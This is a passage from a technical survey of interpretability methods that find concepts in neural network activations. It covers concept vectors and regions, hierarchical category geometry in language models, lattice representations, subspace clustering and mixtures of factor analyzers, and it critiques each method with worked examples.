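where $\ell_{\text{zebra}}$ is the network's score for the class "zebra" before it converts scores into probabilities. $S$ is the rate at which this score rises as $h$ moves along $v$. The concept's overall score for the class, the TCAV score, is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive $S$. In two widely used networks, some of the results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of stripes for zebras.

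Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures as the contrast each time, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. But every run uses the same positive examples, so thirty arbitrary pictures used as the concept might also give consistent scores. It is safer to put many arbitrary sets through the same procedure and compare their scores with the concept's.

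The direction also depends on the contrast set. In the toy layer with axes for films, genre and formality, suppose the analyst contrasts the four film reviews only with the court ruling. The widest-margin linear classifier then has its normal along (8, 0, −4), which mixes being about films with being informal. A more varied contrast set would reduce this mixing. If the analyst instead contrasts reviews of comedies with reviews of thrillers and horror films, the normal is the genre axis, a direction along which film reviews vary. Kim and colleagues recommend contrasting related concepts in this way to draw fine distinctions.

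A concept vector can also pick up whatever accompanies the concept in the examples. In one experiment, the three pictures of stripes most similar to a vector for "CEO" showed pinstripes.

Even a clean concept vector $v$ may not be a shared direction, because a classifier can put all the examples on one side of a boundary even when they are spread widely along $v$. To check whether the examples are close together along $v$, an analyst also has to compute the variance ratio in that direction.

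*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) models a labelled concept's subspace with a Gaussian distribution instead of fitting one vector to the whole training set. A Gaussian in this setting can describe the spread of the vectors obtained by refitting a classifier on different samples, which measures how well the examples determine the direction and shrinks with more examples. It can also describe the spread of the activations themselves, which measures how the inputs in the group differ and doesn't shrink with more examples.

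### Concepts spread over several clusters

The stripes example, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, has no single direction to find. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a density. Given $N$ positive examples with activations $p_i$ and $N$ negative examples with activations $n_i$, the concept density at a point $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \kappa(h, p_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \kappa(h, n_i)$$

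The kernel $\kappa$ measures how close two points are. A common choice is $\kappa(h, h') = e^{-\gamma\|h - h'\|^2}$, which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The density is positive where positive examples predominate.

Put the tiger at (1, 1), the zebra at (−1, −1), the lion at (1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1), with $\gamma = 1$. The density then factorises:

$$\rho(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-(x-1)^2} - e^{-(x+1)^2}\right)\left(e^{-(y-1)^2} - e^{-(y+1)^2}\right)$$

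Each bracket has the same sign as its coordinate, so the density is positive exactly where $x$ and $y$ have the same sign. The striped region consists of two opposite quadrants. The density is about 0.48 at the tiger and zero at the centre of the square.

Computing the density means comparing each new activation with every example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore fit a support vector classifier with the same kernel. The classifier keeps only the examples that define its boundary. The concept activation region is the set of points that this classifier labels positive. For a class such as "zebra", their TCAR score is the fraction of the class's activations that fall inside the region.

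They also prove that with a radial kernel, which depends only on the distance between two points, the explanations stay the same under any transformation of the activation space that preserves distances, such as a rotation, reflection or shift. The result doesn't cover stretching, which can alter the region. It also isn't an advantage over linear methods, since the boundary of a standard linear support vector classifier rotates or shifts with the activations too.

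The experiments used three networks: one that reads handwritten digits, one that separates normal from abnormal heartbeats, and one that identifies 200 species of birds. The concepts were four shape properties of digits (such as containing a loop), four types of abnormal heartbeat, and 112 visual attributes of birds. For each concept, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the classifiers on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested them on 100 new examples. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate than the linear ones, especially in the deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the deeper layers having fewer dimensions, since a flat boundary is easier to find when a layer has many more dimensions than there are examples.

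They also compared each concept's score for a class with the true proportion of that class showing the concept.

| Data | Correlation for region scores (TCAR) | Correlation for vector scores (TCAV) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison inherently favours the region scores. If a region is accurate, the share of a class that falls inside it is close to the true proportion of the class that has the concept, whereas the vector score measures how the output responds to a small change along the vector. Even so, some of the vector scores were hard to defend, such as one linking American crows with yellow wings.

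A more serious problem with the accuracy results is that every concept tested goes unambiguously with particular classes. Loops, for instance, appear in 0, 6, 8 and 9. The last layers of a good digit classifier already put each digit in its own cluster, so a flexible boundary can detect loops by enclosing those four clusters. It could do as well for 1, 2, 5 and 8, which have nothing particular in common. Crabbé and van der Schaar's permutation test shows that most of the classifiers beat chance, but so would a classifier for an arbitrary grouping of digits. A better control would compare each concept with random groupings of the same number of classes.

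Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example has a similar problem. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer using records of 171,942 men, then looked in the network for the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. Classifiers on the last hidden layer recognised each grade with 90–100% accuracy, and patients who died tended to fall in the regions for higher grades. They conclude that the network had implicitly rediscovered the grading system. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so a layer that only passed those scores along could give the same result. The classifiers were also linear, so this example didn't need curved regions.

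Regions for different labels can overlap. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a concept's region is shared with neighbouring concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They counted a "horse" activation as shared if it was at least as close to some activation for a neighbouring concept as two horse activations typically are to each other. The shared fraction was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. These figures partly reflect the choice of labels, because much of the overlap is between a concept and its own subtypes. The neighbours of "dog" included "puppy" and "labrador", and "mare" alone accounted for 0.78 of the horse figure.

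### Vectors for categories

Nested concepts are the subject of Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Their points are words rather than inputs. A language model gives word $y$ after context $x$ the probability

$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$, the unembedding vector, is a fixed list of numbers that the model stores for the word. Adding the same vector to every $\gamma(y)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does stretching the $\gamma$ vectors and compensating in $\lambda$. Lengths and angles among the raw vectors are therefore partly arbitrary. Centring and whitening the word vectors over the whole vocabulary fixes the choice.

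Earlier work had found directions for contrasts such as male and female by subtracting word pairs like "king" and "queen". Only the direction matters for these contrasts, because moving any distance along it makes one side more likely. "Is an animal" has no natural opposite, so there are no pairs to subtract. Park and colleagues represent such an attribute by a vector whose length also carries information. Ideally, all animal words have the same non-zero position along the vector, which sets its length, and words for other things have position zero. In terms of variance ratios, the vector gives both a shared direction and the members' shared value along it.

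A category can also have a shape because its vectors have lengths as well as directions. The vectors for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish end at four points, which are the corners of a tetrahedron, whereas directions alone would give only four rays from the origin. Park and colleagues conclude that simple categories correspond to simplices, the family of shapes that includes triangles and tetrahedra, and that more complex categories correspond to polytopes built from simplices.

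Discriminant analysis can estimate such a vector from a group of words. With group mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, one looks for the direction along which the words lie far from zero relative to their spread:

$$\max_v \frac{(v \cdot \mu)^2}{v^\top C\, v}, \qquad \text{with solution } v \propto C^{-1}\mu$$

The length is then the mean position of the words along the unit vector. For the earlier cluster centred on (3, 0, 0), with variances of 0.01, 1 and 0.01, the method gives axis 1 as the direction and 3 as the length. With few words, the estimate needs the shrinkage and held-out check described earlier.

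Hierarchy adds a condition on angles. Turning "bird" into "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing whether the word refers to an animal, so the step from the animal vector to the bird vector should be perpendicular to the animal vector. If "animal" is (2, 0, 0) and "bird" is (2, 3, 0), the step is (0, 3, 0), which is perpendicular to (2, 0, 0). Birds then have the same values on the first two axes, while animals in general vary along the second.

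Park and colleagues tested these predictions in Google's Gemma model, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by "is a" relations. They later added LLaMA-3 and report that the estimated vectors in both models support the theory.

### A test that nonsense can pass

Two online critiques dispute what the tests establish. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extends the objection to the polytopes and adds theoretical arguments.

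A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose four unrelated words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Unrelated words come close to this in a whitened space with thousands of dimensions. The parent group is all four words, and the child group is any two of them, say the first two. For simplicity, each group's vector is its mean, so the parent vector is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the child vector is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference from parent to child is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the parent vector. The right angle arises because one group contains the other, regardless of what the words mean.

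A different objection concerns where the geometry comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. Let $r_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, divided by what that probability would be if the words were independent. The normalised co-occurrence of the two words is then

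$$M_{ij} = 2\,\frac{r_{ij} - 1}{r_{ij} + 1}$$

The matrix entry $M_{ij}$ is zero if words $i$ and $j$ occur independently and positive if they appear together more often than chance would predict. Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, produces vectors that can be approximated from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Nava and Wyart observe that $M_{ij}$ falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$ between the two words in the WordNet tree. For a small tree of organisms, their fit is $1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}$.

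This assumption determines the order of the directions along which the vectors vary. In a regular binary tree, a vector's position along the first direction depends only on its depth in the tree. The leading directions after that separate the largest branches, such as plants from animals, and then smaller and smaller ones, such as birds from fish. With the fitted decay, the eigenvalue for the plant–animal split in a tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird, fish) is about 1.5 times the eigenvalue for the bird–fish split.

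Nava and Wyart checked this order on many trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors of both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions substantially better than when they shuffled the vectors among the words. They also repeated Park and colleagues' right-angle test. The steps from parent to child were nearly perpendicular to the parent, both in Gemma and in vectors built purely from the fitted decay. With randomly reassigned parents, the angles were far from 90 degrees.

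The right-angle test adds little to their case. In the seven-word tree, again using means, the cosine between the step to "bird" and the parent group's vector is −0.04 for the real parent group (animal, bird, fish) and −0.56 for the wrong one (plant, flower, tree). Seven perpendicular vectors with no hierarchy would give 0 and −0.5, so comparing against random parents mostly tests whether one group contains the other. The order of the splits is much better evidence, because perpendicular vectors of equal length would have no preferred order.

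If the co-occurrence account is right, the hierarchy in the word vectors is real, but it requires neither a special mechanism for handling categories nor exactly perpendicular concept vectors. The account concerns only the hierarchy's origin, so a model could still use geometry it learned from word statistics. The tests also excluded candidate words with several senses and covered only the output vocabulary, so they provide little evidence about how a model represents an ambiguous word in context.

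In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied activations inside the network for names that may take several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". For prompts like "Osaka is part of", they fitted a linear map to approximate how the model computes the parent's activation from the child's (here, Osaka's). They then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent in the space of the children's activations. For geography, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, which is a stricter test than holding out a few cities from a country already in the training set. They kept only relations that the model already answered correctly in multiple-choice questions.

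In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent in 52–93% of cases, depending on the domain. Using the mean of the children's activations as the direction identified it in only 29–47%. The mean of a labelled group was therefore a poor guide to what distinguished the group, possibly because the means of different groups have large components in common.

### Concepts as lists of attributes

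A category vector for birds gives the value that birds share along one direction, but it doesn't break the concept down into the properties that make something a bird. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) proposes that language models represent a concept by its attributes. Xiong combines the linear representation hypothesis with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and attributes.

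| | Flies | Has feathers | Gives milk | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Duck | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Penguin | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Bat | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Dolphin | | | ✓ | ✓ |

For a set of objects $A$, let $A'$ be the set of attributes they all share. For a set of attributes $B$, let $B'$ be the set of objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A' = B$ and $B' = A$, so neither set can grow without the other shrinking. The sparrow and the penguin share only feathers, but the duck also has feathers, so those two birds alone don't form a formal concept with {has feathers}. Adding the duck gives the formal concept ({sparrow, duck, penguin}, {has feathers}).

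One concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's, or equivalently if its attributes include all of the other's. Any two concepts have a meet, the largest concept below both, and a join, the smallest concept above both. An ordered set with this property is called a lattice. The duck's concept has the attributes flying, feathers and swimming, and the bat's has flying and milk. Their join has only the attribute they share, flying, so it also contains the sparrow. Their meet requires all four attributes, and no animal in the table has all of them.

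To connect the table to activation space, Xiong gives each attribute $m$ a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. An object with vector $v$ has the attribute if

$$v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$$

This condition defines a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept's region is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. Suppose flying has direction (1, 0) and threshold 1, and swimming has direction (0, 1) and threshold 2. A duck at (2, 3) satisfies both, while a penguin at (0, 4) satisfies only the second. Subtracting the point (1, 2) from every vector makes both boundaries pass through the origin, and each region becomes a cone with its tip there. Such a shift always exists if the attribute directions are linearly independent. Because real groups overlap at the boundary, Xiong also uses a graded version, $\sigma(\alpha(v \cdot d_m - \tau_m))$. Here $\sigma$ is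 the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply.

The main theorem is that these directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. It is true, but it isn't evidence about language models, because formal concept analysis turns any table of yes and no entries, even a random one, into a lattice. Choosing a cut-off for the graded version produces such a table, and Xiong's proof makes the same reduction. Tests need to check whether the directions recover attributes correctly for new words, and whether the resulting order agrees with known categories.

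Unlike a cluster, a half-space can contain points any distance apart, because it sets a minimum along a direction but no maximum. Park and colleagues make a stronger claim about their category vectors, that members of a category have nearly the same value along its vector. An intersection of half-spaces is also convex, so it can't represent the striped animals at opposite corners of the square.

### The join runs the wrong way

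To score concepts without hard thresholds, Xiong summarises each by a profile $\pi(m)$, the average position of its vectors along each attribute direction. Xiong computes the profile of the meet of two concepts by taking the smaller of their two positions for each attribute, and the profile of the join by taking the larger.

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the duck's profile in the table is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the bat's is (1, 0, 1, 0). The minimum, (1, 0, 0, 0), keeps only flying and is the attribute list of the standard join. The maximum, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the attribute list of the standard meet. The formula reverses these, assigning the minimum to the meet and the maximum to the join.

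The two formulas are therefore swapped. Taking the minimum for the meet and the maximum for the join would be correct for sets of objects, but the order reverses for attributes because a broader concept has fewer of them. Xiong's appendix proves the standard version, in which a join keeps only the common attributes. The main text also correctly defines the meet of two regions by requiring the attributes of both. But it defines their join as the union of the regions, which generally isn't an intersection of half-spaces and, in the example, could leave out the sparrow.

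A separate formula scores whether concept $A$ falls under concept $B$:

$$\text{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\, \sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

$\phi$ gives more weight to the attributes that are prominent in $B$, because $A$ is expected to have them. Xiong scales every profile to unit length, so with 100 attributes a typical entry is about 0.1 in size and every score lies between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. The scores can still rank pairs correctly, but they are not meaningful as probabilities.

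### Results on WordNet

Xiong built five datasets from WordNet, which supplies the terms and the "is a" relations but no attributes. GPT-4o therefore listed attributes for each domain and then marked which terms have each one. Xiong computed each term's vector by averaging the model's last-layer activations over the term's tokens and then over its synonyms. Xiong then used discriminant analysis with shrinkage to find each attribute's direction, and set the threshold at the midpoint between the average positions of terms with and without the attribute.

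The results below are F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which combine precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the method finds). The scores in brackets are for a simpler baseline that uses group means.

| Domain | Terms | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for "is a" relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 (63.7) | 77.1 (66.7) |
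| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 (63.3) | 70.4 (63.8) |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 (68.1) | 75.4 (55.7) |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 (63.9) | 68.3 (59.1) |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 (68.4) | 69.6 (56.8) |

Random directions scored 45–50 on the attributes. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar results on attributes, with a best score of 83.2. Mistral did worse on "is a" relations, and for plants it scored below the baseline (57.1 against 60.5). Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models scored modestly higher on animals, plants and food, and much higher on events and cognition.

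These scores support a limited version of the hypothesis, in which a direction and a threshold can identify many attributes, though with a fair number of errors. The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the models under test. The "is a" scores are more independent because people compiled WordNet's hierarchy. Attributes are also correlated. A direction for "lays eggs" could score well by separating birds from mammals, so it would be useful to know how it classifies a platypus, which is a mammal that lays eggs.

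The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. For each domain, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts with a shared ancestor and a shared descendant, and the method ranked the right answers higher than the baselines did. But the animal hierarchy is nearly a tree, with 7,473 "is a" links for 7,342 terms. In a tree, two concepts can share a descendant only if one contains the other, so most of the animal pairs were probably nested, like "bird" and "animal". Nested pairs are a poor test of combining separate concepts.

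The published examples use pairs of separate concepts, and their meets don't look like intersections. The top answers for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "stallion", which aren't zebras, and those for "dog" and "wolf" include "puppy" and "beagle", which aren't wolves. The joins look better. The list for "dog" and "wolf" includes "predator" and "canine", although it also includes "pet".

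### What a label can establish

There is good evidence that the members of a labelled group share a direction if the variance ratio stays low on held-out members of that group but not on held-out members of random groups with the same size and structure. The random groups are made up of random digits for the digit concepts, and of random words nested in the same way for word hierarchies.

None of this shows that the group could be found without the labels. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a background variance of 1, and the members of a labelled group all have the value 3 on one dimension but vary like other inputs on the rest. A linear classifier would separate the group from nearly all other inputs, and the variance ratio along that direction would be zero. But the expected squared distance between two members would be 8,190, compared with 8,192 for two random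 inputs, so k-means would have almost no chance of finding the group. Members of a group are noticeably closer together than other inputs only if they share many directions, or a few with very large background variance.

A readable direction may also have little effect on the output. Sakata and colleagues fitted maps on one domain, such as places, and applied them to another, such as people. The maps often still identified the right parents, but using the same directions to change the model's answers worked much less well than in the original domain, and for some pairs of domains almost never worked.

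## Subspaces fitted to unlabelled clusters

Without labels, an analyst has to find both the groups and their directions from the same activations. Several methods do this by fitting a separate subspace to each group. That subspace can represent what the members share, how they differ, or a mixture of the two, depending on how the method treats the group's centroid.

### Sparse subspace clustering

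In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) grouped the activations of image classifiers. These networks compute an activation for each location in a picture, so the windows and tyres of one police van can fall into different groups. They defined a concept as a linear subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin, whereas earlier methods had mostly equated a concept with a single neuron or direction.

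Their grouping step doesn't look for activations that are close together. It tries to write each activation as a combination of a few others:

$$h_i \approx \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}\, h_j, \qquad \text{with most } r_{ij} = 0$$

Among the four film reviews from the toy layer, the thriller at (5, 1, 0) is one quarter of the slapstick comedy at (5, −2, 0) plus three quarters of the horror film at (5, 2, 0). The court ruling at (−3, 0, 4) gets no weight because none of the reviews could cancel its formality. An activation can usually be rebuilt this way from a few others in the same subspace, whereas using activations from outside it would take more terms or larger coefficients. An activation that needs large coefficients fits no subspace well. Vielhaben and colleagues discard about a quarter of the activations for this reason and repeat the fit on the rest.

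The coefficients then become the strengths of links in a graph:

$$A_{ij} = |r_{ij}| + |r_{ji}|$$

Spectral clustering divides this graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. It uses the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each point's total link strength on the diagonal and $-A_{ij}$ elsewhere. If the graph has five separate pieces, its Laplacian has exactly five zero eigenvalues. In real data the pieces are never fully separate, so the analyst chooses the number of groups by looking for a gap after the first few small eigenvalues, or fixes the number in advance.

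The resulting groups can contain points that lie far apart. For example, the points (5, 1, 0) and (−5, −1, 0) are more than 10 apart, but each is −1 times the other, so either can be rebuilt from the other with a single term. Opposite points can't occur in the last layer of a ResNet, one of the two types of classifier in the study, because its activations are never negative. But a weak and a strong activation in the same direction can still end up in the same group, however far apart they are.

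Finally, PCA on each group gives a basis for its subspace. Under a rule from 1971, the basis includes only the components whose variance exceeds a set fraction of the largest component's variance, so the dimension can differ between groups.

### Whether PCA subtracts the centroid

Vielhaben and colleagues don't say whether their PCA subtracts each group's centroid first, and the choice changes how to read the basis vectors.

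As shown earlier, centred PCA on the four film reviews finds only the genre axis, while uncentred PCA puts the film axis first. With the centred basis, the review at (5, 1, 0) has a concept part of (0, 1, 0), and its film part, (5, 0, 0), falls in the leftover space outside the concept. If the classifier relied on the film axis to recognise reviews, that axis's contribution would not be attributed to the concept. The uncentred basis includes what the reviews share, but it doesn't distinguish the film axis, which they share, from the genre axis, along which they vary.

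The uncentred version fits the rest of the method better, since the method defines concepts as subspaces through the origin and later decomposes activations without subtracting a mean, but standard PCA software centres by default. The published results don't show which version was used, because with dozens of basis vectors per concept, one concept's basis can capture part of another's centroid. In either case, computing the variance ratio along each basis vector would show which ones the group shares.

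### Splitting a class score into concepts

The networks in the study end with an average over locations and a linear step, so the score for a class is $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the class's weight vector. If the concept subspaces and the leftover space together span the activation space without redundancy, each activation splits in exactly one way into parts $h^{(1)}, h^{(2)}, \dots$, and so does the score:

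$$w \cdot h = \sum_l w \cdot h^{(l)}$$

For one picture of a police van, the two largest contributions came from a concept for windows and livery and a concept for livery alone. Concepts for blue lights, buildings and tyres contributed less.

Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concepts overlap, but splitting an activation into concepts in only one way requires a stronger condition. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane have no direction in common, yet any point in the plane can be written as a sum of vectors along them in infinitely many ways. This probably makes little difference to their main results, where about five concepts of 44 dimensions each sit in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

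Concepts that are not perpendicular are more of a problem. Suppose one concept is the line along (1, 0), another is the line along (0.8, 0.6), and the class weight is (1, 0). The activation (0, 0.6) has a score of zero, but the split gives −0.8 to the first concept and 0.8 to the second. These contributions add up correctly, but neither is very informative about the picture. The contributions of overlapping dictionary directions to a distance partly cancel for the same reason. A variant of the method removes the cancellation by forcing the concepts to be perpendicular, but in that variant a single concept received nearly all the relevance and the rest were almost inactive.

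### Few large concepts or many small ones

To compare methods, the study asks how much of the weight vector lies within the span of the concepts:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\|w^\perp\|^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $w^\perp$ is the part of $w$ outside all of them. The table gives the averages needed to reach $\eta = 0.5$ in a ResNet-50 with updated training, over ten ImageNet classes. The last column multiplies the first two, so it is approximate.

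| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| K-means, then PCA per cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| One PCA on all activations | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional concepts are far more concise, because about 30 times as many one-dimensional ones are needed. But the one-dimensional method covers the weight vector with fewer dimensions in total, so the gain is that a person has fewer concepts to inspect. Even that gain comes partly from grouping many directions into one concept. To show what a concept means, the researchers display the pictures with the longest projection onto its subspace. The length doesn't show which of the 44 directions the activation lies along, so two pictures could score equally high for unrelated reasons.

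The coverage is above chance, since a random subspace of 212 dimensions would cover only about 10% of a weight vector in this layer. Coverage also depends heavily on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached an $\eta$ of 0.89 in the original ResNet-50 and 0.49 in the version with updated training.

In a second comparison, Vielhaben and colleagues erased each concept's area from the pictures, most relevant first, and tracked the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell faster with sparse subspace clustering than with k-means. However, they acknowledge that a method that put the whole object into one concept would make accuracy fall fastest while explaining nothing. They discount the two methods with perpendicular concepts for this reason, so ranking the methods from these curves also requires judging which concepts are informative.

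### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers avoids the ambiguity about the centroid by giving it a separate place in the model. The machine-learning researchers Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described the technique in 1996, and Shafran and colleagues applied it to language models. The model has $K$ regions. To generate an activation, it picks region $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then computes

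$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid. The columns of $W_k$, called loadings, are its directions of variation, and $z$ holds the activation's coordinates along them. The noise $\varepsilon$ is independent in each of the activation's numbers, so $\Psi$ is diagonal. All regions use the same $\Psi$. Each region is then a Gaussian with covariance

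$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

and the probability density of an activation is a weighted sum over regions:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

Training adjusts all the parameters by gradient descent to minimise the average of $-\log p(h)$. This fits the centroids and the directions of variation together, whereas the 2023 method clusters first and then runs PCA.

K-means puts each activation in exactly one cluster, but a mixture gives it a degree of membership in every region, which statisticians call its responsibility:

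$$R_k(h) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

A region's responsibility for an input depends on the region's shape as well as the distance to its centroid. Suppose the film reviews form a region centred on (5, 0, 0), with variances of 0.1, 2.5 and 0.1 on the film, genre and formality axes. A second region of equal weight and the same shape is centred on (8, 4, 0). A review of an unusually violent horror film lies at (5, 4, 0), which is a distance of 4 from the first centroid and 3 from the second, so k-means would assign it to the second region. The mixture divides each squared offset by the variance along its axis, which gives 16/2.5 = 6.4 for the film reviews and 9/0.1 = 90 for the second region, so nearly all the responsibility goes to the film reviews.

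For an activation in region $k$, the best estimate of its coordinates is

$$\hat{z} = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

This resembles projecting the offset onto the loadings, with some shrinkage because part of the offset is probably noise. The region's single loading is about 1.55 along the genre axis, and the model rebuilds the original horror review at (5, 2, 0) as (5, 1.92, 0).

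### Why only the span of the loadings counts

Let $Q$ be any rotation or reflection of the coordinates $z$. Replacing $W_k$ with $W_k Q$ changes the individual loadings but not the region, because

$$(W_k Q)(W_k Q)^\top = W_k Q Q^\top W_k^\top = W_k W_k^\top$$

For example, a region with loadings (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is the same Gaussian as one with loadings (0, 0.71, 0.71) and (0, −0.71, 0.71). In the first version, the loadings are genre and formality, while in the second each loading mixes the two. Both versions fit any data equally well, so which one training returns depends on its random starting point. The data can still determine $W_k W_k^\top$, and with it the subspace that the loadings span.

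An analyst can get individual directions by taking the eigenvectors of $W_k W_k^\top$ in order of variance. These are unique if the variances differ, but choosing them is only a convention, and the direction of greatest variance in a region needn't correspond to any one property.

Rotating the activation space itself does affect the fit. The model assumes that the noise is independent across the coordinates in which the network stores its activations. After a rotation, noise with unequal variances would no longer be independent across the new coordinates, so a new fit could find different regions and subspaces. Probabilistic PCA, a closely related model, avoids this problem because it gives the noise the same variance in every direction.

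### Shared directions from a fitted mixture

The centroid contains the values that a region's members share, and $W_k$ describes the main ways in which they differ, so the loadings alone can't explain why the region is compact. In the region of film reviews, the expected squared distance between two members is twice the total variance, or 5.4, and genre accounts for 5 of that.

The centroid is only half of the explanation, because it gives the members' average position along a direction and not how closely they agree on it. It also contains whatever is common to all activations in the layer. The comparison with the background takes care of both problems, and a fitted mixture contains everything needed for it. With $\bar\mu = \sum_k \pi_k \mu_k$ for the overall mean, the background covariance is

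$$B = \sum_k \pi_k C_k + \sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top$$

The directions that region $k$ shares are then the solutions of $C_k v = r B v$ with the smallest variance ratios $r$. Suppose the background variances in the toy layer are 9 for films, 4 for genre and 4 for formality. The region of film reviews has ratios of 0.011, 0.625 and 0.025, in the same order. The region therefore shares the film and formality directions, and the genre direction, the only one in $W_k$, has the highest ratio.

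The calculation is limited because all regions share the noise matrix $\Psi$. Along any direction $v$ perpendicular to all of a region's loadings, the modelled variance is $v^\top \Psi v$, which is the same for every region. The fit could therefore miss that the film reviews vary unusually little in formality if other texts have the same average formality but vary more. It shows a shared direction only if the centroids differ along it or other regions have loadings along it. The analyst can get a more reliable ratio by computing the covariance directly from the activations assigned to the region, with shrinkage and held-out checks if the sample is small.

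### The regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at layers about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten loadings per region, and trained each mixture on 100 million activations from a large collection of text. They initialized the centroids with k-means on 4 million activations. Initializing them with random vectors gave a poorer fit, with centroids at similar distances from one another.

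Some regions covered a broad theme. One region in Llama contained text about films of many genres, and its loadings separated genre-related themes, much as in the toy layer. Other regions covered a single word or pattern. In a region centred on the word "National", the loadings distinguished contexts such as historic registers, sports leagues and government committees.

GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, labelled a sample of regions as broad or narrow after reading 25 typical contexts from each. It also labelled each end of each loading as semantic or syntactic, based on the 12 contexts with the most extreme coordinates. Gemma's regions became narrower as their number grew, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions. Narrow regions tended to have syntactic loadings, while broad regions tended to have semantic ones. The share of loadings that were semantic rose with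 the number of regions.

The labels for regions are more trustworthy than those for loadings. Three people and the model agreed perfectly on 29 regions. On 58 loadings, agreement averaged 0.29 among the people and 0.44 between the people and the model, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reason may be that individual loadings are arbitrary, so many probably mix several properties.

A single concept often covers several regions (mixture components). Shafran and colleagues sampled regions from the mixtures with 8,000 components, found the three centroids nearest to each, and asked GPT-5-mini how many of those neighbours had the same theme.

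| Neighbours with the same theme | Share of components |
|---|---|
| At least one | 61% |
| At least two | 36% |
| All three | 20% |

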